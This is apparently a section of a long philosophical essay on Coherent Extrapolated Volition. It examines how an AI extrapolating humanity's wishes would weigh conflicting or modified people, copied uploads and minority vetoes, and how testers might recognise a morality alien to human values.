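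Separating learning from drift resolves part of the dispute. One reader said that his ancestors condemned lending money at interest, but would probably change their minds if they could see how loans work in a modern economy. That change would be learning, because facts could persuade the ancestors themselves. The indifference of Fred's descendants to strangers' pain is drift, because Fred already knows everything they know about that pain and would still object. Puberty is harder to classify because it changes what people want without giving them any new argument, but most children expect it and most adults are glad it happened. People might therefore accept some drift if they could foresee the result.

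Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile, meaning that losing a single part can ruin the whole. His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the wish for novelty might bring about the endlessly repeated perfect experience that some of Carlsmith's friends would accept. If Yudkowsky is right, the toy model is too reassuring, because it treats all dimensions alike. It would count a factory worker's removal of his ability to feel bored as a small change, though it might be one of the worst he could make.

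Critics of the fragility argument reply that it applies mainly when one agent has overwhelming power and pursues a single goal without limit. In a world of many competing people, somebody would probably still want novelty, and the rest would have to trade with them. This seems a good reason not to panic about a few workers who don't get bored. But CEV is a proposal for an AI that might have overwhelming power. If nearly everybody had lost the wish for novelty before the AI started, it might spread the effects of that loss much further than they could.

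Hanson's comparison with our ancestors also becomes weaker once people can modify their brains. Ancient Greeks accepted slavery and admired conquest, but their children were born with the same capacities for sympathy and boredom as ours. Those capacities may have limited how much values changed over the last few thousand years, so our happiness with the outcome is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

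## What the extrapolation does with conflicting volitions

Suppose Fred's indifferent descendants are alive when the AI starts, along with many people whose families never edited their genes. The AI works out what both groups would want if they knew more, had more time to think and had spent many years together, and finds that they would still disagree about whether anyone has to help an injured stranger. Saying that CEV is then impossible could mean that no result satisfies everyone, that no result has any useful content, or that nobody can compute the result. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay accepts the lack of unanimity and counts the other two as failures.

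### Disagreement, emptiness and unpredictability

CEV never required unanimity, so it doesn't fail merely because a few people dissent. A more serious problem is that the AI might find nothing that humankind wants in the relevant sense. People often asked Yudkowsky how CEV would force volitions to cohere, and he answered that it wouldn't. If the AI found nothing, it shouldn't hide this by answering an easier question. He would let it try a few reasonable definitions of "want", for example by extrapolating further or carrying out the steps in a different order. If those failed too, it should give up.

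Arbital's account treats an empty result as less trustworthy. If the AI reported no coherent sense in which people want to avoid being turned into paperclips, the programmers should suspect a flaw in their definition of volition before concluding that people lack this shared wish. But they shouldn't keep trying new definitions until one works, because after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

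This suspicion makes sense for baseline humans, who have so much in common. With a heavily modified population, the AI might find little agreement because little exists. The programmers would have to work out whether the definition or the people had caused the empty result, which would look the same in both cases.

The AI might also be unable to predict what people would want. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can simulate a person perfectly with any amount of computing power. He also discusses a ban on simulations so detailed that they become conscious, which could limit accuracy further and might bias the results. But a population can be easier to predict than its members. The AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to something, without knowing what any one of them would decide. He thinks this could be enough for "emergency first aid" to civilisation.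 If the predictions were too spread out even for that, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

Modified people could make such predictions less reliable. Independent errors about individuals tend to cancel out in a large population. But if a million people have the same implant and the AI misunderstands what it does, the AI will be wrong about all of them in the same direction.

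Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolation would remove much of the conflict before the AI has to weigh anything. Some people disagree because they have the facts wrong or have reasoned badly. Others act on impulses they would like to be rid of, or have desires they wouldn't want the AI to count. He also suggests that hatreds tend to cancel out, since Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. But the cancellation depends on people hating different targets. If a large modified group all despised baseline humans, their hatred would add up too.

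### Strong wishes and the power to say no

For the conflicts that remain, Yudkowsky proposes giving a wish more weight if the person feels it strongly or bases it on a settled philosophy, and less if it is muddled or unpredictable. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humankind might outweigh a minor, muddled preference held by 60 per cent.

He also wants it to be easier to stop something than to start it. The AI should need less agreement to rule out a particular disaster than to steer humankind towards a particular future, and doubts about a prediction should weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". If there were an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would treasure cheesecake, the AI shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with it, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

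Yudkowsky gives no formula for this, so the following vote is only an illustration with invented numbers. The AI rates the wishes of 100 people about a proposal, giving each wish a score from 0 to 1 for strength and another for clarity. Muddle and spread both lower the clarity score. The AI multiplies each person's two scores, then doubles the result for opponents. The proposal passes if the supporters' total is larger than the opponents' total.

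Suppose the proposal is that whenever someone is hurt, the AI should alert the nearest person, who must go and help. Baseline people like the idea mildly and vaguely, with a strength of 0.3 and a clarity of 0.5, so each adds 0.15 in favour. Modified people resent the interruption and oppose the proposal with full strength and clarity, so each adds 2 against it. If 6 people out of 100 are modified, the proposal passes by 14.1 (94 × 0.15) to 12. If 7 are modified, it fails by 13.95 to 14. A modified minority of 7 per cent can therefore block a proposal that the other 93 per cent mildly like.

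A proposal that everyone favours still passes, however many modified people there are. Fred's descendants don't care about strangers, but they would want the AI to deflect an asteroid about to hit their planet.

Other numbers give quite different results:

| What the two groups want | Each baseline person adds | Each modified person adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline people mildly in favour, modified people strongly against | 0.15 for | 2 against | Fails with 7 or more modified people |
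| The same, but the modified people's clarity is only 0.5 | 0.15 for | 1 against | Fails with 14 or more |
| Baseline people in favour with strength and clarity of 0.9, modified people strongly against | 0.81 for | 2 against | Fails with 29 or more |
| Modified people strongly in favour, baseline people mildly against | 0.3 against | 1 for | Passes with 24 or more |
| Modified people strongly in favour, baseline people strongly against | 2 against | 1 for | Passes with 67 or more |

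Under these rules, a small modified minority would be much more likely to stop the AI from acting than to take it over. Blocking a proposal that the others mildly want takes 7 modified people, but imposing one that the others mildly dislike takes 24. If both sides feel equally strongly, the modified people need a two-thirds majority to get their way.

The rules also give more weight to people who are certain and passionate, and designers could produce both qualities. An implant that gave Fred fierce and unshakeable opinions about everything would raise his weight from 0.15 to 1. A thoughtful neighbour would count for less because they saw something in both sides of each dispute.

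Arbital mentions an alternative that could limit this effect, Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model". Bostrom devised it for a person who is unsure which of several moral theories is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, where they have limited influence and can use most of it on the decisions that matter most to their theory. If CEV treated people the same way, a minority of vegans could protect animals, because few others would care enough about hurting animals in a rich future to use their own influence on it. A Fred who felt strongly about everything would have to choose where to use his share.

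### When a majority can change the rules

Yudkowsky soon withdrew these rules from the first stage of CEV and kept them mainly as an option for the world that people might later choose to live in. His reason was that rules of compromise are very hard to remove. If every change to the procedure needs a compromise, so does abolishing compromise, and humankind might never get far from the programmers' first attempt. So he thought that a sufficiently strong majority might have to be able to rewrite the procedure completely.

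This removes much of the minority's protection. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20 per cent of people would turn out to care about kindness after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone with a computer do whatever they like with it, including creating and torturing conscious beings. They might also exclude the 20 per cent from the procedure, or make sure that those people grew up selfish too. He calls this "a real possibility". He still wouldn't write a list of rights into the first procedure to prevent it, because he thought if he wrote ten, he would get at least three wrong. In his view, the programmers could refuse to run the AI or switch it off before its final start, but they shouldn't steer it.

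Yudkowsky's example doesn't involve modification, but modification could produce the same split. A modified majority could exclude the last baseline humans, or a baseline majority could exclude modified people, such as those who had given up sleep or romantic love, merely because they were strange.

The majority wouldn't even need to feel strongly. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers AIs that satisfy the Condorcet criterion, which means they must choose any option that would beat every other option in a two-way majority vote. If 51 per cent of people agreed about everything and thought it would be "sort of nice" for the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible, any such AI would do so. Under the invented rules above, the proposal would lose by 7.65 to 98, because the victims would object far more strongly than the majority cared. Leaving something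 like those rules out of the first round of CEV would therefore be a serious loss.

Giving minorities more power also has dangers. In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg to Bostrom's parliament. In this parliament, the delegates bargain, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen one becomes dictator. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* supposes that a tiny number of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The fanatics aren't bluffing to get a better deal. The thought experiment also assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so better extrapolation wouldn't solve the problem.

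The note on Arbital gives a numerical example of a similar case. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If a dictator is chosen at random and anyone outside that 1 per cent would create heaven, the average outcome for the rest is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the fanatics everything in return for not being tortured. Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. Modified people would make the problem more urgent, because a designer could create fanatics whom no argument would persuade.

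Arbital also proposes a remedy for a selfish majority. The AI would first extrapolate everyone, then extrapolate only the people who had contributed to the project and let them accept or reject the result as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again but leave out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors would then vote again, and the AI would shut down if they rejected the second result. Someone who thinks it is fine to disregard others has little ground to complain if the AI leaves out that part of him.

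This filter would probably remove the indifference of Fred's descendants without removing the descendants themselves. It would do less about modified people who sincerely cared about everyone's welfare but had a strange idea of it, such as those who wanted to give everybody the same permanent bliss. It would also be useless if the contributors had the implant themselves.

### Infants, brain damage and a collective start

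Many of these problems would disappear if the AI extrapolated each person separately and gave everyone their own wish. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because nobody would have the authority to replace an individual procedure if it were a mistake. The programmers' first guess about where one person's rights end and another's begin would remain in force forever. If a collective procedure is a mistake, the people it extrapolates can still decide to replace it with an individual one.

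Yudkowsky's main example is infants. An AI that followed only a six-month-old's mind might turn the baby into a kind of super-infant while its parents watched in horror. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might lack the moral and social understanding to want what others would call a rescue. Yudkowsky expects that most people would want some influence over such cases. For example, they might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require anyone outside it to grow into it before deciding what to become next, as a six-year-old would have to reach 18 first.

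He doesn't claim to know that this is right. A civilisation in the thirty-second century might be used to minds much stranger than super-infants and see no reason to interfere. He argues that choosing an individual procedure would settle in advance a question that a collective one leaves open.

Modified people could fall on either side of this line. If most people are baseline humans, they might decide that Fred's implant is a kind of brain damage and require him to recover his sympathy before his wishes count. Many readers would welcome that. But if most people had the implant, they could use the same reasoning to treat sympathy as a disorder and make the remaining baseline humans lose it. The idea of an acceptable starting mind doesn't determine which group needs treatment.

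The collective start therefore protects people from being trapped in a state that a wiser version of them would have hated, but it lets a majority decide which states those are. Yudkowsky asks whether people are really sure they don't want a "tyranny of the 95% majority", and their answer probably depends on whether they expect to be in that majority.

### Changes that people already wish for

Being modified doesn't necessarily put someone in conflict with baseline humans. Fred hopes to lose his hatred, and his volition about murdering Steve already depends on that imagined change to his mind.

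Suppose there are two Freds, and one takes a drug that really does remove his hatred of Steve. He looks back at the plan to kill Steve and is appalled. The other Fred still hates Steve, but the AI predicts that he would be just as appalled if he became the man he wants to be. The two Freds therefore have the same volition about Steve, even though only one has been modified. An AI that compared only their present wishes would conclude that they disagree about killing him.

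The drug and the sympathy-removing implant both change what Fred feels, but while he still hates Steve, he would welcome the drug and be horrified by the implant. So the number of modified people is by itself a poor guide to how much conflict there will be. A million people who had made themselves more patient might make CEV easier, because the AI would have less to extrapolate.

However, some wishes for self-improvement could increase disagreement. Yudkowsky points out that uncertainty about what kind of person to become can affect millions of later decisions. One Fred might want to be gentler and another braver, and each might choose a modification that made him surer of his ideal. They might then have much less in common than two undecided Freds would have.

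### Whether anything would be left

In a LessWrong debate, one participant argued that CEV would have to either oppress people or do nothing. The participant said that many people would like people such as the participant's friends to be dead, and that nothing suggests everyone who wants this is stupid or badly informed. An intelligent, well-informed psychopath would, in the participant's view, also have different values even after reflection. The participant concluded that no value would survive extrapolation in everyone, so an AI that required complete agreement would produce nothing, while one that required less would impose the majority's wishes on the rest.

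Others replied that many people who want someone dead are making a factual mistake, such as believing in a god who demands it. The participant thought such believers might want to create their god if they learned the truth. Someone else expected CEV to do nothing about any conflict it couldn't resolve.

But an AI this powerful can't avoid affecting the outcome. As another reader observed, doing nothing favours a group that can defend itself, but if the group is weak and persecuted, it favours the persecutors. Yudkowsky's preference for preventing over acting has the same problem. Suppose modified parents want to give their children the implant and baseline humans want to stop them. The AI can describe a ban as preventing implants or as interfering with parents, and its answer may depend on which description the programmers had in mind.

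People can share some values without sharing all of them, which weakens the argument that CEV would be empty. That argument also depends on CEV needing everyone's agreement. Yudkowsky never required this, so a psychopath's dissent wouldn't cancel everyone else's wish not to be murdered.

How much agreement the AI should require is harder to settle. One participant in a related discussion pointed out that if the threshold is too high, a small group who believe death is good for people could stop the AI from making anyone immortal. If it is too low, 99 per cent of people could agree to kill the other 1 per cent for fun. CEV can't choose the threshold, because the AI needs one before it can finish the first extrapolation. Counting opposition double, as in the worked vote, is a similar choice that no fact about human wishes can settle.

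The same participant would rather extrapolate a small, trusted team, who would agree about more. Someone else had suggested that such a team would care about everyone anyway, so the result would be much the same. The participant replied that there would then be no reason to think the team was safer. If the results would differ, leaving most people out overrules them, and a team of baseline humans would solve the problem of alien morals by ignoring anyone who might have them.

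People who are optimistic about CEV often appeal to abundance. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum predicts that extrapolating his brain alone would give the same final answers as extrapolating all of humankind. He reasons that the universe contains so much that he would soon run out of selfish wishes, and would want the rest to go to the welfare of others. A commenter on Arbital's page accepts that having far more resources would end most conflict if people only wanted happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the world as a whole. These wishes compete almost by definition, since fulfilling one uses resources that could have gone to another.

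Modification could weaken the argument from abundance further. There is a limit to how much food a baseline human can eat, but an upload who wanted as many copies of himself as possible would never have enough computers. Even so, indifference is easier to accommodate than hostility. Fred's descendants might be content with a distant planet where nobody has to help strangers, and most baseline humans could live happily without them. The conflict would return if baseline humans cared about the injured people on that planet, as we would expect people who care about strangers to do.

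### Contradictions within one person

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has raised the worry that even a single person's wishes may contradict each other. If so, CEV could run into trouble before the AI compares different people's wishes, and modified people would only add to an existing problem.

One LessWrong reader described himself as a shifting alliance of smaller agents, each with its own aims, and thought most people are the same. On this view, asking whether Fred is selfish is like asking whether New Jersey is selfish. Extrapolating Fred means deciding which of his agents' aims prevail, and an aim that loses within Fred might have more support among other people. For example, most of Fred's desires need company, so his fondness for solitude might do better in a vote of all humankind than in a vote among his own desires.

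Arbital's answer is that an AI can help people even if their preferences are inconsistent. Suppose someone who is offered two pizza toppings at a time prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. Experiments in behavioural economics have found circular preferences like these. It would be absurd to refuse to feed this person because their preferences are circular. The AI could offer them all three pizzas at once, or work out which one they would enjoy most. It could also explain the problem and see what they asked for then, or leave the choice to them and make sure the pizza wasn't poisoned.

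This is convincing for a choice about pizza, but less so when the inconsistency concerns what kind of person to be, as with a patient who approves of his recklessness only while his brain stimulator is on. The AI can't leave that choice to him without first deciding whether the stimulator should be on when he makes it. If the AI included both versions of him, his volition would be badly muddled and, under Yudkowsky's original rules, would count for little.

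Designers might also create people with no inner conflict. Such people would be easier to extrapolate than ordinary humans, and under the original rules their wishes would carry more weight. But an ordinary person's contradictions often come from caring about several things that compete, such as honesty and kindness. Removing that person's kindness would make them more consistent, but few people would think it made them wiser.

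### Copied voters

All the examples so far assume a fixed number of people, but uploads could change that number by copying themselves. Suppose 100 baseline people mildly favour the rule about injured strangers and one upload strongly opposes it. The rule passes by 15 to 2. If the upload then doubles his number three times, there are eight of him, and the rule fails by 15 to 16.

In a story discussed on LessWrong, Dr Evil exploits this by filling the world with copies of himself before the AI starts. The AI could count identical copies as one person, but he could make each copy slightly different. One reader noted that this could also happen by accident. A scientist who had never heard of CEV might copy himself into trillions of branches to test trillions of hypotheses, planning to merge them when he had the answer. If the AI started before the merge, it would mostly extrapolate his volition.

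Copying could also be an ordinary part of the economy. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, predicted that fast and cheap copying would make evolution a powerful influence on human values again. Most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short, and they would reproduce quickly while wages fell. An AI running CEV in such a world would find billions of people who sincerely wanted copying to continue, because the minds that wanted less of it had left fewer copies.

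The programmers could give each original person one share of influence and divide it among that person's copies. That would stop Dr Evil, since a trillion versions of him would have no more influence than he had alone. But two copies of Fred who had lived apart for a century could differ as much as brothers do, and it would seem unfair to give each of them half of what a stranger gets. The programmers would also need to set a date after which a copy counts as a new person, and anyone who knew the date could make copies early enough to qualify.

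The reader who described the scientist also noted that ordinary births raise a slower version of the same problem. A culture that encourages large families will have more people in the extrapolation base than one that doesn't, and few people would suggest reducing its children's share for that reason. Modified people who passed the modification on to their children could become a majority in a few centuries without copying anybody.

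## How to tell whether a morality is alien to human values

Modified people would threaten CEV mainly if their morals were alien and would still conflict with baseline morals after a full exchange of facts and arguments. Nobody can wait for that exchange to finish, so anyone deciding whether Fred's indifferent descendants were a danger would need something easier to check. It's also unclear whether the idea of an alien morality makes sense.

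### A morality that nobody could translate

The most alien morality imaginable would be one that no baseline human could understand at all. Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) gives a reason to think that nobody could ever recognise such a morality. The paper discusses conceptual schemes, which are supposed to be ways of dividing up the world. If two schemes differed completely, people with one couldn't translate what people with the other said.

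If some beings made noises that we couldn't translate, we would need some other reason to think the noises were a language. One suggestion is that a language organises experience. Davidson replies that you can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it, so these beings would have to pick out separate experiences, such as losing a button or feeling warm, much as we do. Another suggestion is that the beings' sentences fit the evidence. But sentences that fit all possible evidence are simply true, and Davidson thinks we don't understand what it means for a foreign sentence to be true apart from translating it.

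He then considers languages that we can partly translate. If a friend with good eyesight and a clear view sees a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", a slightly different kind of sailing boat, he probably uses the word differently from us and hasn't mistaken one boat for the other. We can work this out only because we assume that he is right about most other things, so we need a great deal of agreement with someone before we can identify a disagreement.

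Suppose Fred's great-granddaughter calls a man "kind" because he walked past an injured stranger. She may be wrong about what the stranger wanted, use "kind" to mean something like "discreet", or have different values from ours. To find out, we would have to know what else she thinks, such as whether she believes that broken legs hurt and would want a splint for her own. If we could make no sense of any of her apparent moral claims, we would have no reason to think they were about right and wrong. So we could detect an alien morality only if we mostly understood it.

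This leaves plenty of room for conflict, because two people can understand each other perfectly and want opposite things. Davidson's method of interpretation could even hide a conflict. An interpreter who always looked for agreement could keep translating the great-granddaughter's "kind" as "discreet" and never notice that she didn't care about the stranger.

His argument poses more of a problem for what Yudkowsky calls long-distance volitions, which a person's present self would find "blankly incomprehensible". If nobody can understand what the AI has extrapolated, it is unclear why anyone should call it a wish.

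### Moral Twin Earth

Even if we can translate someone's moral words, they may not mean quite what ours mean. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in lakes and taps looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Most philosophers agree that "water" refers to H₂O when we use it and to XYZ when our twins do. If we say a glass of XYZ isn't water and our twins say it is, we aren't contradicting each other.

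Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* discusses a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. Two peoples both use the word "good" to decide what to do, and both take it very seriously. But people on Earth apply it to whatever produces the most happiness, while their twins apply it to whatever they could will everyone to do as a universal law. If "good" worked like "water", which refers to whatever substance its speakers use it for, the two peoples would be talking about different things. Horgan and Timmons think this is clearly wrong, because if an Earthling calls it good to kill an innocent person to save many others and a twin denies it, they seem to disagree.

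Horgan and Timmons were arguing against philosophers such as Richard Boyd, who think that moral words refer to natural properties roughly as "water" does. Jorn Sonderholm has argued that people's intuitions about the Moral Twin Earth case are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended those intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

Väyrynen thinks that whether two peoples mean the same thing by "good" depends on whether they would agree if they kept reasoning. If they would, they were already talking about the same thing, and one or both had a poor theory of it. Boyd interprets historical disputes about slavery and the divine right of kings this way. If the two peoples would never agree, even without bias or bad luck, they must differ in some other way. They may use "good" for different purposes, or one people may start from less accurate beliefs or reason by less reliable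 methods. Väyrynen argues that in each of these cases it is no longer clear that they mean the same thing.

A shared moral vocabulary is weak evidence that a modified human shares the morals of baseline humans. Fred's descendants might use "good" to praise people, raise children and settle quarrels, and still apply it by a different standard. They would agree with baseline humans about most cases. Many acts on Moral Twin Earth produce happiness and also follow rules that would be acceptable as universal laws, so a visitor who asked only about feeding children or keeping promises might never find the difference. Testers would have to look for the rare cases where the two standards conflict.

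For CEV, it matters less whether the two groups mean the same thing by "good". If one group wants the AI to send help to injured strangers and the other wants it not to, the AI has the same problem whatever philosophers decide about the word. But Väyrynen's question about further reasoning is also the question in the working definition of an alien morality, and the most direct way to investigate it is to argue with people and see how they respond.

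### Arguing with them

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky has Sally ask Bob whether most humans could be persuaded that abortion is wrong. Bob thinks so. Sally thinks most would come to agree with her if they knew the same facts and had heard the same arguments. Each therefore treats their disagreement as something they can argue about.

Testers could do the same with a modified group by first settling the factual disputes, then letting each side present its best arguments over months or years, and seeing whether anyone's moral views changed. Suppose a modified man opposed helping strangers only because he thought help made people weak. Good evidence that it doesn't might change his mind, and if it did, the testers would rightly conclude that his morals weren't alien.

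Yudkowsky adds a test for people who may not respond directly to argument. If a fully informed psychopath would choose to take a pill that made him care about others, he still shares a moral frame of reference with the rest of us, even though he doesn't care about anyone yet. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if he learned that brain damage had impaired his ability to care. For Fred, the equivalent could be an offer to switch off his implant.

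Offering the pill would give the right result for a patient who remembers ordinary guilt and wants it back. But people can accept or refuse a pill for the wrong reasons. A prisoner with psychopathy might take it to get parole. One reader pointed out that a gay man might well refuse a pill to change his orientation, however much he knew, and that this wouldn't show his morals were alien. Another asked about ordinary people who would take a pill that made them psychopaths. A third guessed that many would if it had few social consequences, and someone else thought even more would if they saw it as self-defense.

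Moral argument also fails to settle some disagreements between baseline humans. One reader didn't eat steak because cows might feel pain and fear death, and wondered whether brain scans of cattle could settle the matter. Another agreed about the cows but still thought eating steak was a good idea. A third had long moral conversations with several people and concluded that their premises were too different from his for a sensible discussion, because he, unlike them, made his own happiness his highest goal.

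The philosopher Richard Chappell, to whom the essay replies, objected that some people are impervious to reason. Bob might insist that abortion is wrong even though this contradicts other things he believes, and perhaps nothing short of brain surgery would change his mind. Chappell would still say that Bob is mistaken and disagrees with Sally. If Chappell is right, someone who can't be persuaded may be stubborn rather than have alien values. A modified man whose implant made him certain of all his opinions would fail the test of persuasion even if those opinions were ordinary.

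The test would be just as uninformative if persuasion succeeded too often. Another reader remarked that a general AI could probably convince a person of almost anything. Yudkowsky answered that an extrapolation should use a stricter standard than whatever a superintelligence can talk someone into. The testers would therefore have to distinguish arguments from manipulation, and people disagree about that distinction too. In ordinary life, Yudkowsky advises, if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should stop arguing and accept that, because humans are too fond of interfering with others for their own good.

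### Asking informed people to judge

Testers could ask each group what it thinks of the other's values, without trying to change anyone's mind. They would teach a panel of baseline humans about the modified people's lives, then ask whether the panel could accept the modified people's values. A modified panel would judge baseline values in the same way. People can accept a value without adopting it. For example, most people don't mind that monks live in monasteries, even though they don't want to live in one themselves.

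This would probably work for the drug that made Fred more patient, since neither panel would see anything wrong with the other's way of life. It would also expose a serious conflict over injured strangers. The baseline panel would find it intolerable to neglect them, and the modified panel might object just as strongly to a duty to help.

An endorsement test is risky because people often reject what merely shocks them. Yudkowsky imagines America in 1800 seeing America in 2000. Some people would be horrified that the federal government forced every state to treat black people as persons. Abolitionists might be pleased that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. An endorsement test in 1800 could have condemned the morals of 2000 as alien, although many of the changes were improvements.

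Yudkowsky thinks that some feature of a good future is guaranteed to horrify us, just because it will be better than the present. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he suggests that Benjamin Franklin would probably agree that life had improved by the early twenty-first century but would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened by it. The past seemed strange to Yudkowsky too. The characters in 1950s films, whom he called "aliens from the past", seemed odder to him than most of the extraterrestrials in recent films.

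Shock doesn't show that a change was good, either. A comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Eutopia is Scary* describes a European peasant from around the year 1000 who visits ancient Rome and would be horrified too, although he would be going back in time. First reactions show how unfamiliar something is, and perhaps little else.

The testers could reduce false alarms by giving the judges longer to learn. Someone from 1800 who spent a year with an interracial couple and their children might lose his disgust. But if he spent thirty years in modern America, he might approve of it only because he had become a modern American. As a precaution, the testers could send some modified people to live among baseline humans for equally long. If everyone came to approve of wherever they had been living, their approval would be better evidence of habit than of moral merit.

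Judges may also dismiss values that depend on experiences they have never had. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases the value of other minds on how closely their experiences resemble human ones. A commenter answered with a story about aliens who enjoy friendship and sex, as we do, but know nothing of romantic love, art or humour. If the aliens applied the same rule to us, they would see no value in most of what we enjoy. If they could feel the pain of a stabbing but not of burning or drowning, they might see no reason to rescue us from a fire.

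The post's author replied that such aliens would disagree with his values, but that nothing could prove them objectively wrong. Even if he is right, the example counts against treating unfamiliarity as a sign of alien morals. Modified people with a new emotion might organise their lives around it, and unmodified people judging them could easily mistake an unfamiliar pleasure for a moral defect.

### Why familiar people are easy to misjudge

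Judges can also fail to notice values that are very different from theirs. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky argues that we understand other people by using our own brains as models of theirs, which he calls "empathic inference". Brains are too complicated for us to calculate what they will do, so we imagine being angry, or believing what the other person believes, and see what we would want. This works fairly well because human brains are so similar, but it fails for a mind that has emotions we have never felt or lacks ones we would feel in its place.

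Film-makers give crystal or slime-covered aliens human jealousy and anger without noticing. We would be even more likely to wrongly assume human emotions in a modified human, who might look like our cousin and have gone to the same school. If Fred's descendants said "I'm sorry for your loss" at funerals because they had learned that it avoided conflict, most people would assume they felt sympathy.

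One reader objected that a general warning against assuming that aliens are like humans does little good, because people need to know when they are most likely to make the mistake. With modified people, that would probably be when the modification leaves their face, voice and manners unchanged. Another reader remarked that a human who lacks a familiar feature is easier to imagine than one who has an extra feature. Judges might therefore understand what it means to have no sympathy, but not what it is like to have an emotion that nobody has felt before.

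Besides interviewing the modified people, a panel would need to know what their modification did to their brains, and what they do when helping others requires a sacrifice and nobody is watching.

### Tracing the steps

If testers can't trust their impressions of the result, they could look at how people came to have their values. They would reconstruct the series of modifications and check whether the person at each stage understood and approved of the next one. A man whose employer had secretly given him an implant would fail this test, while the Fred who took a drug because he wanted to stop hating Steve would pass.

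The surgeon's family would pass too, so approval at every step isn't enough to rule out an alien morality.

Davidson's thought experiment shows a further weakness. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Many small differences might seem to have added up to a language completely beyond us, but Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they told us so, we might start to doubt our translation of Saturnian. Likewise, suppose Fred's daughter assures him that her children are still decent people, and her children say the same about theirs, and so on. By the tenth generation, he is relying on nine people's word, and each may have used "decent" a little differently.

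It would be safer to skip the intermediaries and ask Fred directly about the tenth generation, after explaining how they live and why. He would reject their indifference, so the testers would catch what the step-by-step check had missed. But Fred might also reject harmless changes, as Americans in 1800 would have.

People can also acquire good values through a process they never approved of. Nobody consents to their upbringing. A bad-tempered man might become gentle after a stroke, and it would be silly to call his gentleness alien.

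It may be more useful to ask what kind of step each one was. If an argument changed the daughter's mind, Fred can judge it for himself. If a drug made her stop minding other people's pain, he can't reach her new view without taking the drug. A step is especially suspicious if it altered the feelings that the person then used to approve of the next one. The family's first step, the drug that steadied the surgeon's hands, did this.

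### Going by ancestry

Tim Freeman, a LessWrong writer, proposed a definition of humans that avoids examining anyone's values. It accompanies his story *The Aliens have Landed!* and is meant to let an AI recognise humans. The AI would pick a time such as the present, when people don't commonly manipulate genomes, and count everyone genetically human at that time. It would then add all their descendants who came about naturally, provided that nobody had manipulated them in certain ways between conception and the present.

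An AI could apply most of this using birth and medical records. It would correctly set apart a laboratory-grown person designed without sympathy, and it would never mistake an eccentric baseline human for an alien.

A definition of humans based on whether anyone had altered them would exclude a girl whose parents had a single gene corrected to prevent a fatal inherited disease, even if her morals were the same as her brother's. It would also include a person who had inherited psychopathy without anyone's interference. Knowing that someone intervened can help us find where alien morals might be, but not whether they are there. Much would also depend on which manipulations the AI ruled out, since vaccination and schooling alter people too.

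Freeman suggests it might be simpler to count only the people alive at the start. Those people care about their descendants, so an AI that cared about them would look after their descendants too, and no one born later would need to be classified. But Fred could love his great-grandchildren and still reject their values, so the AI's care might not give the great-grandchildren what they wanted.

### Comparing questionnaires

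Psychologists measure moral values with questionnaires, and they could give the same ones to baseline humans and Fred's descendants. Before comparing the scores, they would have to check that the questions measured the same things in both groups. Suppose one question asks whether it is wrong to hurt an animal and another asks whether it is good to comfort someone who is crying. Baseline humans who agree strongly with one tend to agree strongly with the other, because both answers depend partly on sympathy. Fred's descendants might object to hurting animals only because animals are someone's property. Their answers to the two questions would then be mostly unrelated.

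Psychologists call this check a test of measurement invariance, and it has several levels. The same questions should go together in both groups, they should indicate the underlying value about equally well, and people with equally strong values should give the same answers. If the last condition fails, a difference between the groups' average scores may only mean that one group uses the top of the scale more freely.

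If the questionnaire passed, the testers could check whether modified people differed more from baseline people than existing cultures differ from one another. Suppose they had data from 50 societies, and the largest gap between any two was 1.5 standard deviations. A modified group that was 3 standard deviations from even the nearest society would be well outside the known range. The nearest society is the right comparison because a group that differs greatly from Americans might be much like people in Fiji.

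The known range depends on which societies the testers include. If they studied only rich countries, the values of an ordinary fishing village might look alien, and they can't survey past societies such as ancient Greece. The check on structure can also give false alarms, since widely used moral questionnaires have often failed it between existing countries. A different structure is therefore not enough to show that someone's morals are alien.

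A questionnaire could also mislead testers about people with new bodies. Fred, who runs on electricity, is horrified by the idea of cutting off someone's power. This would look like a new value, although it follows from an old principle.

Other conflicts might not show up in the scores. Classical and negative utilitarians would agree with most of the same statements about preventing suffering, so ordinary questions wouldn't separate them. Indifferent people could learn which answers others expect and give them.

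### Roden and lives that don't exist yet

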